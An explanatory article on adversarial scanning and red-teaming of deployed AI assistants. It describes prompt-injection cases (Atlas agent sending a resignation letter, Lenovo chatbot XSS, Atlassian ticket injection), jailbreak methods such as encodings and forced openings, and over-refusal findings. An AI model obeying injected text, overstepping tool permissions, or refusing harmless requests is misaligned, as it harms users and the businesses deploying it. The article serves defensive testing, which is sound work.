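# Adversarial scanning of deployed AI systems: how it is done, why systems fail it quickly, and what the results show

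## What an adversarial scan tests

An adversarial scan is an automated test that sends many hostile inputs to an AI system and grades the responses. Vendors who run these scans report that AI systems break within minutes, including those that companies describe as mature, meaning past the trial stage and under proper controls. Zscaler, a security company that sells these scans, reports a median of 16 minutes to the first critical failure in its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) and says the risk exists "even in mature environments".

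Whether the two claims conflict depends on what exactly the scan attacks and on what counts as breaking.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a language model together with the instructions, tools and other components around it. For example, an online shop might have a customer-service assistant that answers questions from company documents and can issue refunds. The language model produces the text. The shop's developers start every conversation with *system instructions* to be polite, refund only within 30 days and not discuss competitors. A *retrieval* component searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to what the model receives. *Tools* are functions the model can call, in this case to look up an order or pay a refund. *Permissions* limit those tools, for instance by allowing refunds only to the card that paid and only up to $200. An *input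 filter* screens messages before they reach the model, and an *output filter* screens replies before the customer sees them.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The input filter passes the message, and retrieval fetches the returns policy. The model receives one text containing its instructions, the policy and the complaint. It calls the order tool, gets the record, calls the refund tool and writes a reply, which the output filter checks.

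Hostile text can enter at several of these steps. The most obvious is the customer's own message, including attachments such as a photograph of the kettle with writing on it. If the shop has indexed product reviews together with its policies for retrieval, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the model. Tool results can also carry hostile text, since an order record may contain a delivery note that the customer wrote. SC Media, a security trade publication, says that when models use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting them to tools and data, malicious instructions in a tool's output can alter the model's later actions in the same session. An attacker may also have tampered with the model or its training data before the shop bought it. A scan that only sends messages and reads replies is poorly suited to finding such tampering, because the evidence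 is in the training pipeline.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's AI red team, describes a hypothetical scammer who attacks an email-summarising assistant without ever talking to it. The scammer sends the assistant's user an email containing hidden instructions to output a malicious link. The user, who trusts the summary, may click on the link.

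The same paper warns that attacks on a bare model may not work on the product built around it, and that testing the model alone misses weaknesses in filters and databases. *Out on the GenAI Wild West*, a test of two models from early 2025 by the consultancy ControlPlane, suggests how much one added part can matter. ControlPlane put 1,133 attack scenarios (381 of them counted twice) to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with and without an open-source filter called LLM Guard. In the harder phase, the filter cut the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek R1 from 32.0% to 4.9%. For o3-mini, the same filter removed only 37% to 49% of successful attacks. Neither set-up had company documents or a refund tool, so the shop could learn little about its own assistant from these figures. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, advises developers to test the real agent with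 its tools attached, because some failures, such as an agent exceeding its remit, appear only then.

### Basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example with the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The part of a scan that tests for one kind of failure | A set of requests for another customer's address |
| Variation | A change in an attack's form | The same request in another language, or in an encoding |
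| Strategy | The way attempts are sequenced | Several harmless questions about delivery, then the hostile one |
| Grader | The rule, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded | A second model that checks each reply for an address |
| Attack success rate | The share of attempts graded as successful | 30 leaked addresses in 1,000 attempts, or 3% |
| Direct prompt injection | Text typed by the user that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions | A customer's message that overrides the refund rules |
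| Indirect prompt injection | The same kind of text, hidden in content the system reads | A product review that contains orders for the assistant |
| Jailbreak | An input that makes a model produce content its safety training or filters should block | A request for dangerous instructions in the guise of fiction |

Tools and papers differ in their vocabulary. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a free scanner of that name, in which variations are "buffs" and graders are "detectors". They also discuss widely circulated jailbreak prompts under the heading of prompt injection, so the line between those two terms is not firm. Academic papers tend to call the grader a judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as a function $J$ that takes a response $R$ and the harmful request $P$ behind it, and returns 1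 for a success and 0 otherwise. Over $n$ attempts the attack success rate is then

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).
$$

Zscaler's scanner began as a SplxAI product. According to SplxAI's *Test Case Parametrization*, each test case combines a strategy, a variation and a "red teamer", which is an instruction to the attacking model about how to write its messages. One red teamer has the model imitate an ordinary user and write no hostile prompts. A failure in such a scan may therefore have occurred in a normal conversation, without any attack.

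Not every failure is a security breach in the usual sense. Zscaler's *Automated AI Red Teaming*, a marketing document, lists four risk categories: security, safety, trustworthiness and hallucination, and business alignment. A scan can record a failure when the shop's assistant recommends a rival's kettle as well as when it gives out an address. Derczynski and colleagues argue that what counts as an attack depends on what the application's builder intended, and that someone must therefore state a policy before anyone can say it was broken. A travel site, for example, might want its assistant to discuss competitors.

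Scan coverage is also hard to compare between products because the published totals have no common unit. Zscaler advertises more than 25 prebuilt probes. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 probe categories in garak, most with one to five probes each. NVIDIA, whose researchers helped build garak, cites over 120 vulnerability categories.

### Brittleness, from images to language

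Brittleness is the tendency to work on ordinary inputs and fail on slightly altered or hostile ones. CIO Dive, a trade news site, called the systems in Zscaler's report "brittle", but researchers have documented the property since 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice and made image classifiers name the wrong object. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so that a classifier labelled it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence. Language systems had the same weakness. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to reading-comprehension passages, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues attached computer-optimised strings of characters to harmful requests, and strings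 they had built on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. These systems and the exact figures are now out of date, and attacks have since come to require less skill. Much of the early work relied on calculations through the model's internals, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple manual techniques often work as well or better. In one of their cases, a model that accepted both text and images usually refused a typed request for illegal content but often complied when the same sort of instruction appeared as writing on a picture.

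### Four kinds of test

A company can test its assistant in at least four ways, and they support different conclusions.

A *benchmark* puts a fixed set of questions to every system and scores the answers, so it can rank systems or show that a new version does better than the last. Many benchmarks contain nothing hostile. If the shop's assistant answers 95% of a set of refund questions correctly, the shop has learned how it treats honest customers. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* documentation notes that a high quality score and an undefended jailbreak "are both true at once". Safety benchmarks do include harmful requests, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that these benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already defined. Derczynski and colleagues add that such tests lose value over time, as developers work to score highly against known attacks without making the system more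 robust in general.

An *adversarial scan* looks for many categories of failure at once. Derczynski and colleagues compare their scanner, garak, to Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak sends prompts, up to thousands in a run, and its detectors analyse the responses. A recorded failure is good evidence of a weakness, because a person can check the transcript of the prompt and the response. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. SplxAI's *Probe Run View* explains that "passed" in Zscaler's scanner means the test did not detect the vulnerability. Another wording might still have found it. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of prompts covers only a limited part of what a user could type, so garak also includes adaptive probes, which write new attacks based on the target's responses.

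In a *penetration test*, a security specialist tries to break into the software and infrastructure. SC Media describes the usual steps as reconnaissance, scanning, enumeration, exploitation, and then whatever the access makes possible. For the shop, the tester might check whether one customer can log in as another, or whether the refund service accepts a payment order from someone without authority to give it. A successful break-in shows that an attacker can reach something they should not. The test may not examine the model's behaviour, so a shop that does very well on it can still have an assistant that gives out refunds on request.

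SC Media goes further and says that testers of AI systems cannot follow this course, because an attack on a model yields manipulated output rather than control of a machine. That is true of a model by itself but not of many deployed systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which the team used prompt injections in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. The team then used an indirect injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and executed it to extract private user data.

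A *red-team exercise* starts from a goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing the harm first and working backwards to the paths that could lead to it. For the shop, the goal might be to obtain $10,000 in refunds, and the team could combine a fake review, a patient conversation and a telephone call to a human employee. The exercise can show that a determined attacker could cause a particular harm, and how. It does not produce a rate, and it gives little assurance about goals that nobody pursued. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity. It argues that a red team should look beyond software and also question governance and the assumptions behind a design, and it criticises AI companies for testing only what they have already built. Not everyone on the team needs to be a specialist. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public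 exercises in which people without security training look for failures that experts might not anticipate, for example in other languages and cultures.

Sellers and researchers do not use these names consistently. Zscaler calls its scanner "AI red teaming". Chouldechova and colleagues use "red teaming" for the whole field, automated or not, while a study that NVIDIA summarises lists manual work as one of red teaming's defining characteristics. A buyer who reads that a product "passed red teaming" therefore has to ask what the testers did.

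### Why exploits are hard to repeat

Ordinary software testing depends on repetition. A tester finds an input that breaks the program, and the developer runs the same input, sees the same fault and repairs it. The team then adds the input to the checks it runs on every later version, and that check fails if the fault comes back.

A language model disturbs this routine because its reply to the same prompt can vary. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable choice. Outputs often vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable piece. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000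 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. They differed because of how the server grouped requests for processing. With software that removed the effect of the grouping, all 1,000 completions were identical. Settings that force this consistency reduce the server's throughput by roughly a third, and according to *GYROval*, hosted model services do not guarantee consistent outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also cites experiments in which outputs varied despite zero temperature and fixed random seeds.

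The target may also change between tests. Derczynski and colleagues note that providers update models while they are in use, sometimes from day to day. The shop's assistant changes too when a new policy document or batch of reviews alters what retrieval gives the model.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report that a jailbreak prompt that had succeeded against its target worked in only 5 of 10 further attempts. Some of this inconsistency can come from the grading model rather than the target. In their controlled tests, the success rate fell as they required more consecutive "harmful" verdicts, but not when they removed the randomness from the grading model.

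A tester can reproduce an attack's success rate, so SC Media overstates the difficulty when it concludes that reproducible exploits are "impossible" under standard methods. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, accept that a success rate belongs to one session and may not recur, and suggest running the test many times to get a usable average. Checking a fix also takes many attempts. Suppose an attack on the shop's assistant succeeds one time in ten. A developer who changes the system instructions and retries the attack once will see a refusal nine times in ten even if the change did nothing. If the attempts are independent, twenty refusals in a row would still occur by luck about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and it takes 29 to bring that below 5%.

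Some faults in the assistant do repeat exactly. If the refund tool has no upper limit, the limit is missing on every run, and only the model's decision to call the tool varies. A developer can confirm that fault by checking the permissions once and fix it in ordinary code.

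## Why deployed AI systems fail quickly

A scan tends to find failures early for five reasons. A language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Its safety training covers some forms of a request better than others. Its replies vary and each attempt takes little effort, so a scan soon finds even rare failures. The application around the model also has faults. Finally, many of a company's rules exist only as sentences in the system instructions, where nothing enforces them.

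Better models may shrink some of these problems. Others call for a change in what the system is able to do.

### Instructions and data in one text

The online shop's assistant receives its system instructions, the retrieved documents and the customer's message as a single sequence of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Developers can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in a product review from steering the reply the way a sentence from the developers would.

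Database software once had a similar-looking fault called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Many websites put visitors' text directly into these commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own and the database would run it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats the text only as data, whatever it contains.

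Language models have no equivalent fix, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post the centre published on 8 December 2025, David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

David C's post lists several partial defences. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction, mark outside content as data, or run a detector over it. Each lowers the chance of a successful attack, but each imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop"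 prompt injection.

Two weeks later, OpenAI came to much the same view of its own product, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It then makes the best available case that a company can still keep the problem under control.

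OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that has led to success. The attacking model could test a draft attack in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and respond, and revise the draft. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead followed instructions in the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks of this kind and gave the new version to all Atlas users. It expects that repeating this cycle will make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

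The two posts therefore agree that nobody should wait for a complete fix. OpenAI relies mainly on finding and repairing weaknesses faster than outsiders can exploit them, while David C wants developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage in advance.

David C's argument from the structure of the model shows that nobody can guarantee the model will ignore an injected instruction, but it does not show how often an attack will work. A model might resist all but one attempt in a million without any enforced boundary. OpenAI's method could in principle produce a model that resistant, but the post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so a reader cannot tell how much it helped. The attacking model also found strategies that had appeared neither in OpenAI's human red-team campaign nor in outside reports, which is a reason to be careful with any claim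 that earlier testing was thorough. However, the attacking model could read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users, so an outside attacker would have a harder job.

### Uneven safety training

Jailbreaks are possible for different reasons. The standard account, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), proposes two explanations and uses them to design attacks.

Wei and colleagues called one explanation *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. For instance, the attacker makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. The model complies with the instruction about the opening because it looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening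 in ordinary text, so the model then gives the harmful answer. Wei and colleagues tested this by changing the opening to a plain greeting, and GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful answers.

The other explanation is *mismatched generalisation*. The general training data are far larger and more varied than the safety training data, so a model may have learned to read a rare encoding without ever having seen a refusal in it. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered some that it would otherwise have refused.

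Attacks built on the two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red-team tests, and on over 96% of all the requests evaluated. The targets, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but the claim that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves has lasted. The reasoning was that a more capable model can also interpret more forms of a request that its safety training never covered.

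Recent tests support a more complicated version of this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Each model received both sets in plain text, and again with letters replaced by look-alike characters inside a template that announced the encoding. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

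| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, look-alike letters | Harmless, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The strange lettering did not reduce the models' refusals of harmful requests, and Mistral refused many more. The simplest reading of mismatched generalisation predicts fewer refusals. But the models also began refusing harmless requests, and Llama refused both kinds equally often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. A scan that sends only hostile inputs would still give Llama an excellent score.

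The older prediction was more accurate for a different set of characters, mathematical bold letters. Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests and Llama 59%. The effect therefore depends on both the model and the encoding. Zhang and colleagues also tested the template with ordinary text. On two of the four models, the template rather than the strange characters accounted for the loss of discrimination.

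Zhang and colleagues then followed one model family through a complete published training process. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text, and from 20 to 46 with look-alike letters. Training helped in both conditions but barely changed the difference between them, which went from 35 points to 34. All of these models are small, and the researchers make no claim about the largest commercial ones.

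Differences between languages are also hard to predict. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English requests with translated ones and with versions adapted to local culture. English results did not predict safety in other languages, so a company has to test its system in every language its customers use. The Llama model failed most often in English. Cultural adaptation lowered attack success for five of seven leading open models on one test set and raised it for some others.

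*aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation that included frontier models, found similar unevenness between topics and types of attack. It reports a 47-point gap between categories in its jailbreak tests. It compares current safety training to overfitting, where a model does well on cases like those in its training data and badly on new ones. This helps explain why scans that cover many categories find a failure, since a scan succeeds if the developer missed even one form of a request.

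### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In 2024 Qi and colleagues offered a further explanation, which researchers call *shallow alignment*. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, according to the account of this idea by Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A model that starts with an apology goes on to refuse, but one forced to start with an agreeable opening tends to complete the harmful answer.

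Lyu and colleagues explain this through the way training adjusts a model. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict how it will continue. Suppose that after some position $t_c$ the model already gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They show that, at the start of safety training,

$$
\left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t}) \right\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{for } t > t_c .
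$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{:t}$ is the reply so far, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $C$ is a constant. The left side measures how strongly a small change in the parameters would change the predictions at that point. When $\epsilon$ is small, the later tokens contribute very little to the training update, so nearly all the adjustment is to the opening of the reply.

The assumption of near-certainty is an idealisation. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues say only that this supports a softer form of the assumption. When they inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal, the model could continue with harmful content even after a long stretch of refusing, so longer refusals alone are not enough to prevent it. This attack requires access to the model's unfinished reply, which a customer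 chatting with the shop's assistant would not normally have.

Other work suggests that shallow alignment is a defect of particular training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far safety training lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, its staged training method raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a typical token became about 8,000 times less likely than in a model without safety training, up from about 27 times. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signals of harmfulness persist inside the model while it writes an unsafe answer, though the model does not use them. The model became more likely to refuse when the researchers interrupted its reply with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

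The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and does not show that safety training is merely a filter added on top. So shallow alignment is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, but fixing it would not help a model that fails to recognise an encoded request as harmful.

### Cheap attempts

An attacker who fails can easily try again. A scan of several thousand prompts would probably find a weakness that shows up once in 500 attempts, while a developer who tried a dozen messages by hand would almost certainly miss it. Ordinary customers can also trigger failures by accident. If the shop's assistant has 100,000 conversations a month and breaks a rule in one of every 10,000, that is about ten failures a month without any attack.

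Random variation in output only partly explains why systems fail quickly. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, where replies vary least, and most of their attacks worked without any adjustment to the target. Their best attacks also remained effective at a higher temperature. The number of ways to phrase a request matters at least as much as randomness, since an attacker who is refused can reword the request instead of repeating it. Automated attackers do this well. OpenAI built one that learned from each failure, and OpenAI expects such attackers to improve as the underlying models do. Better models may therefore be less likely to fail on any one attempt, but they may also help attackers make better attempts.

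A defender can make it harder to keep trying attacks. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and he advises companies to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attack in its early stages. The shop could suspend a customer's access after five rejected refund calls in an hour. That would hinder an impatient attacker, but not one who spreads the attempts over many accounts or practises on another product that uses the same model.

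This defence affects how to interpret a scan's results. If the shop's security team has exempted the scanner from its limits, the scan can send messages faster than any customer could. A failure found within minutes is still real, but an outsider might need much longer to find it, or might lose access first.

### Faults in the application

Some failures have little to do with the model. In August 2025, the news site Cybernews described a flaw in Lena, the GPT-4-based customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website. According to its article *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a single message of about 400 characters was enough to exploit the flaw. The message contained an ordinary product question, followed by instructions that led the chatbot to put web code into its reply.

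Lenovo's server then saved the reply in the conversation history without removing the code. When the customer asked for a human, a support agent opened the conversation, and the agent's browser ran the code. The code sent the agent's session cookie, the small file that keeps the agent logged in, to a server the attacker controlled. Anyone who has that cookie can enter the support system without a password. Security specialists call this flaw *cross-site scripting*, and it is much older than chatbots.

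Cybernews said its researchers did not try to install anything or move further into Lenovo's network, so the more alarming consequences in its report are possibilities. Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting vulnerability and said it had fixed it.

The researchers blamed "people-pleasing" by language models and poor checks on input and output. The checks seem more important. If the support system had displayed every reply as plain text, the chatbot's code would not have run. If the model had refused this particular message, the flaw would have stayed hidden until someone found another wording. A scan that only checks replies might also have missed how serious the problem was, because the damage occurred later, in an employee's browser.

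Asana, a project-management service, reported a failure that did not result from a hack. On 1 May 2025 it released a server that let AI products reach customers' data through the Model Context Protocol. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice to customers, which said that a bug could have exposed one organisation's information to users of the server in other organisations. Each user could have reached only the kinds of items that their own permissions covered, such as projects and tasks. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

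The bug had been there for about five weeks, and even then a customer who relied on Asana's public status page would not have learned of it straight away. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), which copies that page's updates, shows "maintenance" from 5 June and the first mention of a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified affected customers.

The case shows that connecting a model to company data means writing new software, and that this software can fail to keep customers' data separate. The fault did not involve the model or its safety training, and the case is no evidence that language models are brittle. Logging in as two different organisations and comparing what each can see would be a better test for this fault than sending thousands of clever messages.

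A more typical danger arises when a system reads an outsider's text and acts on it with an employee's authority. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a demonstration by Cato, a security company, against a Model Context Protocol server from the software company Atlassian. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asked the AI assistant to process the ticket, it followed the instructions using the employee's permissions. It could then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. This was a demonstration rather than a known attack, but it needed no unusual conditions. The assistant read untrusted text, could reach private data and could write where an outsider would see it, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

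The same problem appears in the shop if the developers leave authorisation to the model. The system instructions may restrict refunds to the buyer, but if the refund tool pays whenever the model calls it, a customer who persuades the model can get a refund for someone else's order. More generally, David C advises developers to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do whatever the model's tools can do.

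### Rules that exist only in the prompt

The shop's system instructions also tell the assistant to talk only about the shop and not to discuss competitors. In many deployments, an instruction like this is the only control, and no program checks whether the reply mentions another brand.

General safety training is unlikely to help. A model developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud, but doesn't know this shop's policy. Training may even work against the shop's rule. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, as Wei and colleagues note, and a request to compare two kettles is harmless. The shop's one-sentence instruction to decline therefore has to override a great deal of training to help.

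How serious these failures are depends on which rule the assistant breaks. Few security teams would worry about an assistant that recommends a rival's kettle, and a scan that counts this together with a leaked address makes the system look worse than it is. But a system instruction may also forbid the assistant to promise a discount or give medical advice, and breaking these rules matters more because a customer may act on what the assistant says.

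Models may well improve here, since developers are already training them to give system instructions priority over other text. But a model that applies "stay on topic" strictly may also refuse a customer's reasonable question, such as whether a kettle from another brand uses the same filter. *How I Aligned Your Model* found this trade-off in safety training, where GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that refused most reliably, also refused between 32% and 45% of harmless requests.

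It is more useful to ask, for each rule, whether ordinary software could enforce it. The 30-day limit on refunds is easy to enforce because the order record contains a date that the refund tool can check. With that check in place, the assistant might still promise a late refund, but it could not pay one. The ban on discussing competitors is harder to enforce. A filter can catch brand names but will miss a competitor described without a name, and it may block a customer who only wants to return a gift. For a rule like that, the shop may have to accept some failures and decide in advance how many.

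### What needs a change of design

Better training can probably help most with shallow refusals and failures to obey system instructions. It can also extend safety to more languages and encodings, although Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that making a model safer in plain text does not by itself make it equally safe in those other forms. Training cannot repair the faults at Lenovo and Asana, which were in ordinary code. No one has shown how training could guarantee that a model will never follow an instruction hidden in its data, and even a small chance matters when attackers can easily try many times. Where a single successful attack would do too much harm, the protection has to come from outside the model.

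David C therefore puts most weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning limits in ordinary software that work the same way whatever the model produces. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should have only tools that a stranger would be allowed to use.

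Several people's text may reach the model together. The natural extension of the rule is to allow only those actions that every one of them could take. If $P_i$ is the set of actions open to person $i$, the assistant may perform only the actions in

$$
P = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_k .
$$

In the shop, a customer may look up their own orders and claim a refund to their own card, but a stranger who posts a product review may not do either. While the model's context contains only the customer's message and the shop's own policy, the model can use the order lookup and refund tools for that customer. Once retrieval adds a review, the software should switch both tools off. A hostile review could still distort an answer, but it could not issue a refund or look up an address.

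The rule makes the assistant less convenient. If a customer writes that other reviewers had the same leak and asks for a refund, the assistant cannot help. The shop could avoid this problem by splitting the task between two calls to the model. The first reads the reviews and returns only a number, such as how many mention a leak. The second handles the refund and never sees the reviews. If the software rejects anything but a number, a hostile reviewer could falsify the number but could not use it to pass an instruction. David C cites two 2025 papers, by Debenedetti and colleagues and by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, as early work on designs that limit the effects of prompt injection.

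An agent such as the one in Atlas is much harder to restrict, because its purpose is to read text from anywhere and then act for the user. Under a strict version of the rule, it could summarise the inbox but not send a reply. OpenAI lets the agent act but has it ask for confirmation before certain steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It also advises users to stay logged out of websites when a task does not require an account, and to give narrow instructions instead of telling the agent to take whatever action is needed. These measures help, but confirmation depends on the user reading each request properly, even after many requests in one day. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be the wrong place to use a language model.

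Even a well-designed assistant can keep failing scans. Suppose the shop caps refunds in code, separates customers' records properly, displays replies as plain text and disables the assistant's tools whenever a review enters the conversation. An attacker can no longer use the assistant to empty the refund account, but can still get it to insult a customer, invent a returns policy or praise a rival's product, and a broad scan will record each of these as a failure.

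## Setting up and running a scan

The result of a scan depends heavily on how the tester sets it up. Two testers could scan the shop's assistant with the same tool and report very different failure rates if one gave the tool the system instructions and allowed ten retries while the other did neither.

### Permission and the choice of target

The tester first gets written permission from the shop's management. Other companies may also need to agree. The company that hosts the language model will see thousands of hostile requests from the shop's account and may suspend the account. The refund tool may call an outside payment firm. Messages may also travel over another company's service. Zscaler's scanner, for example, can test chatbots through Slack, WhatsApp and Microsoft Teams.

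A useful permission names the systems, accounts and tools the scan may touch, the dates it may run, and a person who can stop it at any hour. It also lists what is off limits, which for the shop might include the courier's tracking system and real customers' accounts.

The tester then decides whether to scan the whole application or only the model. Zscaler's scanner can do either. To scan only the model, the tester connects to it directly and pastes in the system instructions, which leaves the shop's filters and refund tool out of the test. This is easier and suits a shop that is still choosing a model. Microsoft, which offers its cloud customers a hosted scanner called AI Red Teaming Agent, recommends scanning at that stage, again when developers upgrade the model, and again before release. To support a claim about the deployed assistant, the tester needs to scan the whole application.

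Even then, the tester has to check how much of the assistant's behavior the scanner can observe. When Zscaler's scanner tests an application over the web, it reads the chatbot's message from the part of each response that the tester specifies. If the assistant writes that it has refunded an order, that text does not show whether any money moved. It is worse if the assistant pays a refund and then writes something bland, because a scanner that reads only the message might record a pass. The shop can catch both errors by making the test copy return a list of tool calls with each reply, or by comparing the refund ledger before and after each attempt.

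Microsoft's scanner inspects tool outputs when it tests agents for prohibited actions or data leaks. In December 2025, however, it could do so only for agents hosted on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and it did not support functions that customers had written. It probably would not have supported the shop's refund tool.

A scan can also target either the live assistant or a copy. Scanning the live assistant tests the real filters, documents and usage limits. But it may also trigger real refunds, put customers' addresses into transcripts that an outside company stores, and send hundreds of invented complaints to human staff. Microsoft recommends a "purple environment", its name for a non-production copy with resources configured like those in production.

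Copies tend to become different from the deployed system over time. If developers have switched off the copy's input filter to make debugging easier, the scan reports failures that no customer could cause. The scan also cannot find an injection that arrives through a product review if the copy doesn't include the reviews.

The shop can run most of the scan on the copy and then try a few of the successful attacks on the live assistant. It should choose attacks that do no damage if they work, such as a request for the system instructions. If an attack works only on the copy, the shop should find out which difference in the setup explains it.

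The copy of the assistant being scanned should stay unchanged until the scan is finished. Zscaler's scanner can resume an interrupted run from where it stopped, so if the assistant were updated during the interruption, the run would mix results from two versions.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as a failure

*Scans*, Palo Alto Networks' documentation for its security scanner, describes three types of scan that differ in how much the attacking model is told about the target. In a black-box scan, the model is told nothing and asks the assistant what it is for. In a grey-box scan, the tester supplies some details, such as the underlying model or the goals worth attacking. In a white-box scan, the tester also supplies the system instructions.

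A black-box scan most closely resembles a stranger's first hour with the assistant. A white-box scan is better for finding faults to repair, because the attacking model can target specific rules and the shop does not have to assume that its instructions will stay secret. If a report gives the time to first failure but not what information the attacking model was given, readers cannot tell how long an outsider would have needed.

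What a scan can find also depends on the account it uses. An anonymous visitor may be unable to reach the refund tool, in which case the scan will miss the most expensive failures. The shop should create two test customers, each with their own orders, so that the attacker can log in as one and try to access the other's account. To test injection through reviews, the tester also needs to be able to post a review in the copy.

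Planted data make leaks easy to recognise. The tester gives the second customer an address that exists nowhere else, so any reply that contains it is a leak. Otherwise, a grader who sees a plausible address cannot tell whether the assistant retrieved it or made it up. Microsoft's scanner similarly uses synthetic financial, medical and personal data and searches the agent's output for matching patterns. To test indirect injection, it pairs harmless user requests with mock tool outputs that contain a hidden attack. Microsoft warns that synthetic data do not represent the distribution of real data. Pattern matching can also miss an address that the assistant spells out or translates.

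Before the scan, the tester writes down what counts as a failure for each probe. Zscaler's *Business Alignment* describes a probe suited to the shop, which tries to make the assistant approve refunds or discounts, confirm contracts, or provide unlisted services without authorisation. If the assistant replies that a refund "should be possible", the shop could count that as a failure, or it could count only a definite promise or only an actual payment. Each threshold is defensible, but the same transcripts might give failure rates of 20%, 5% and 0% respectively. A team that chooses the threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the most convenient one.

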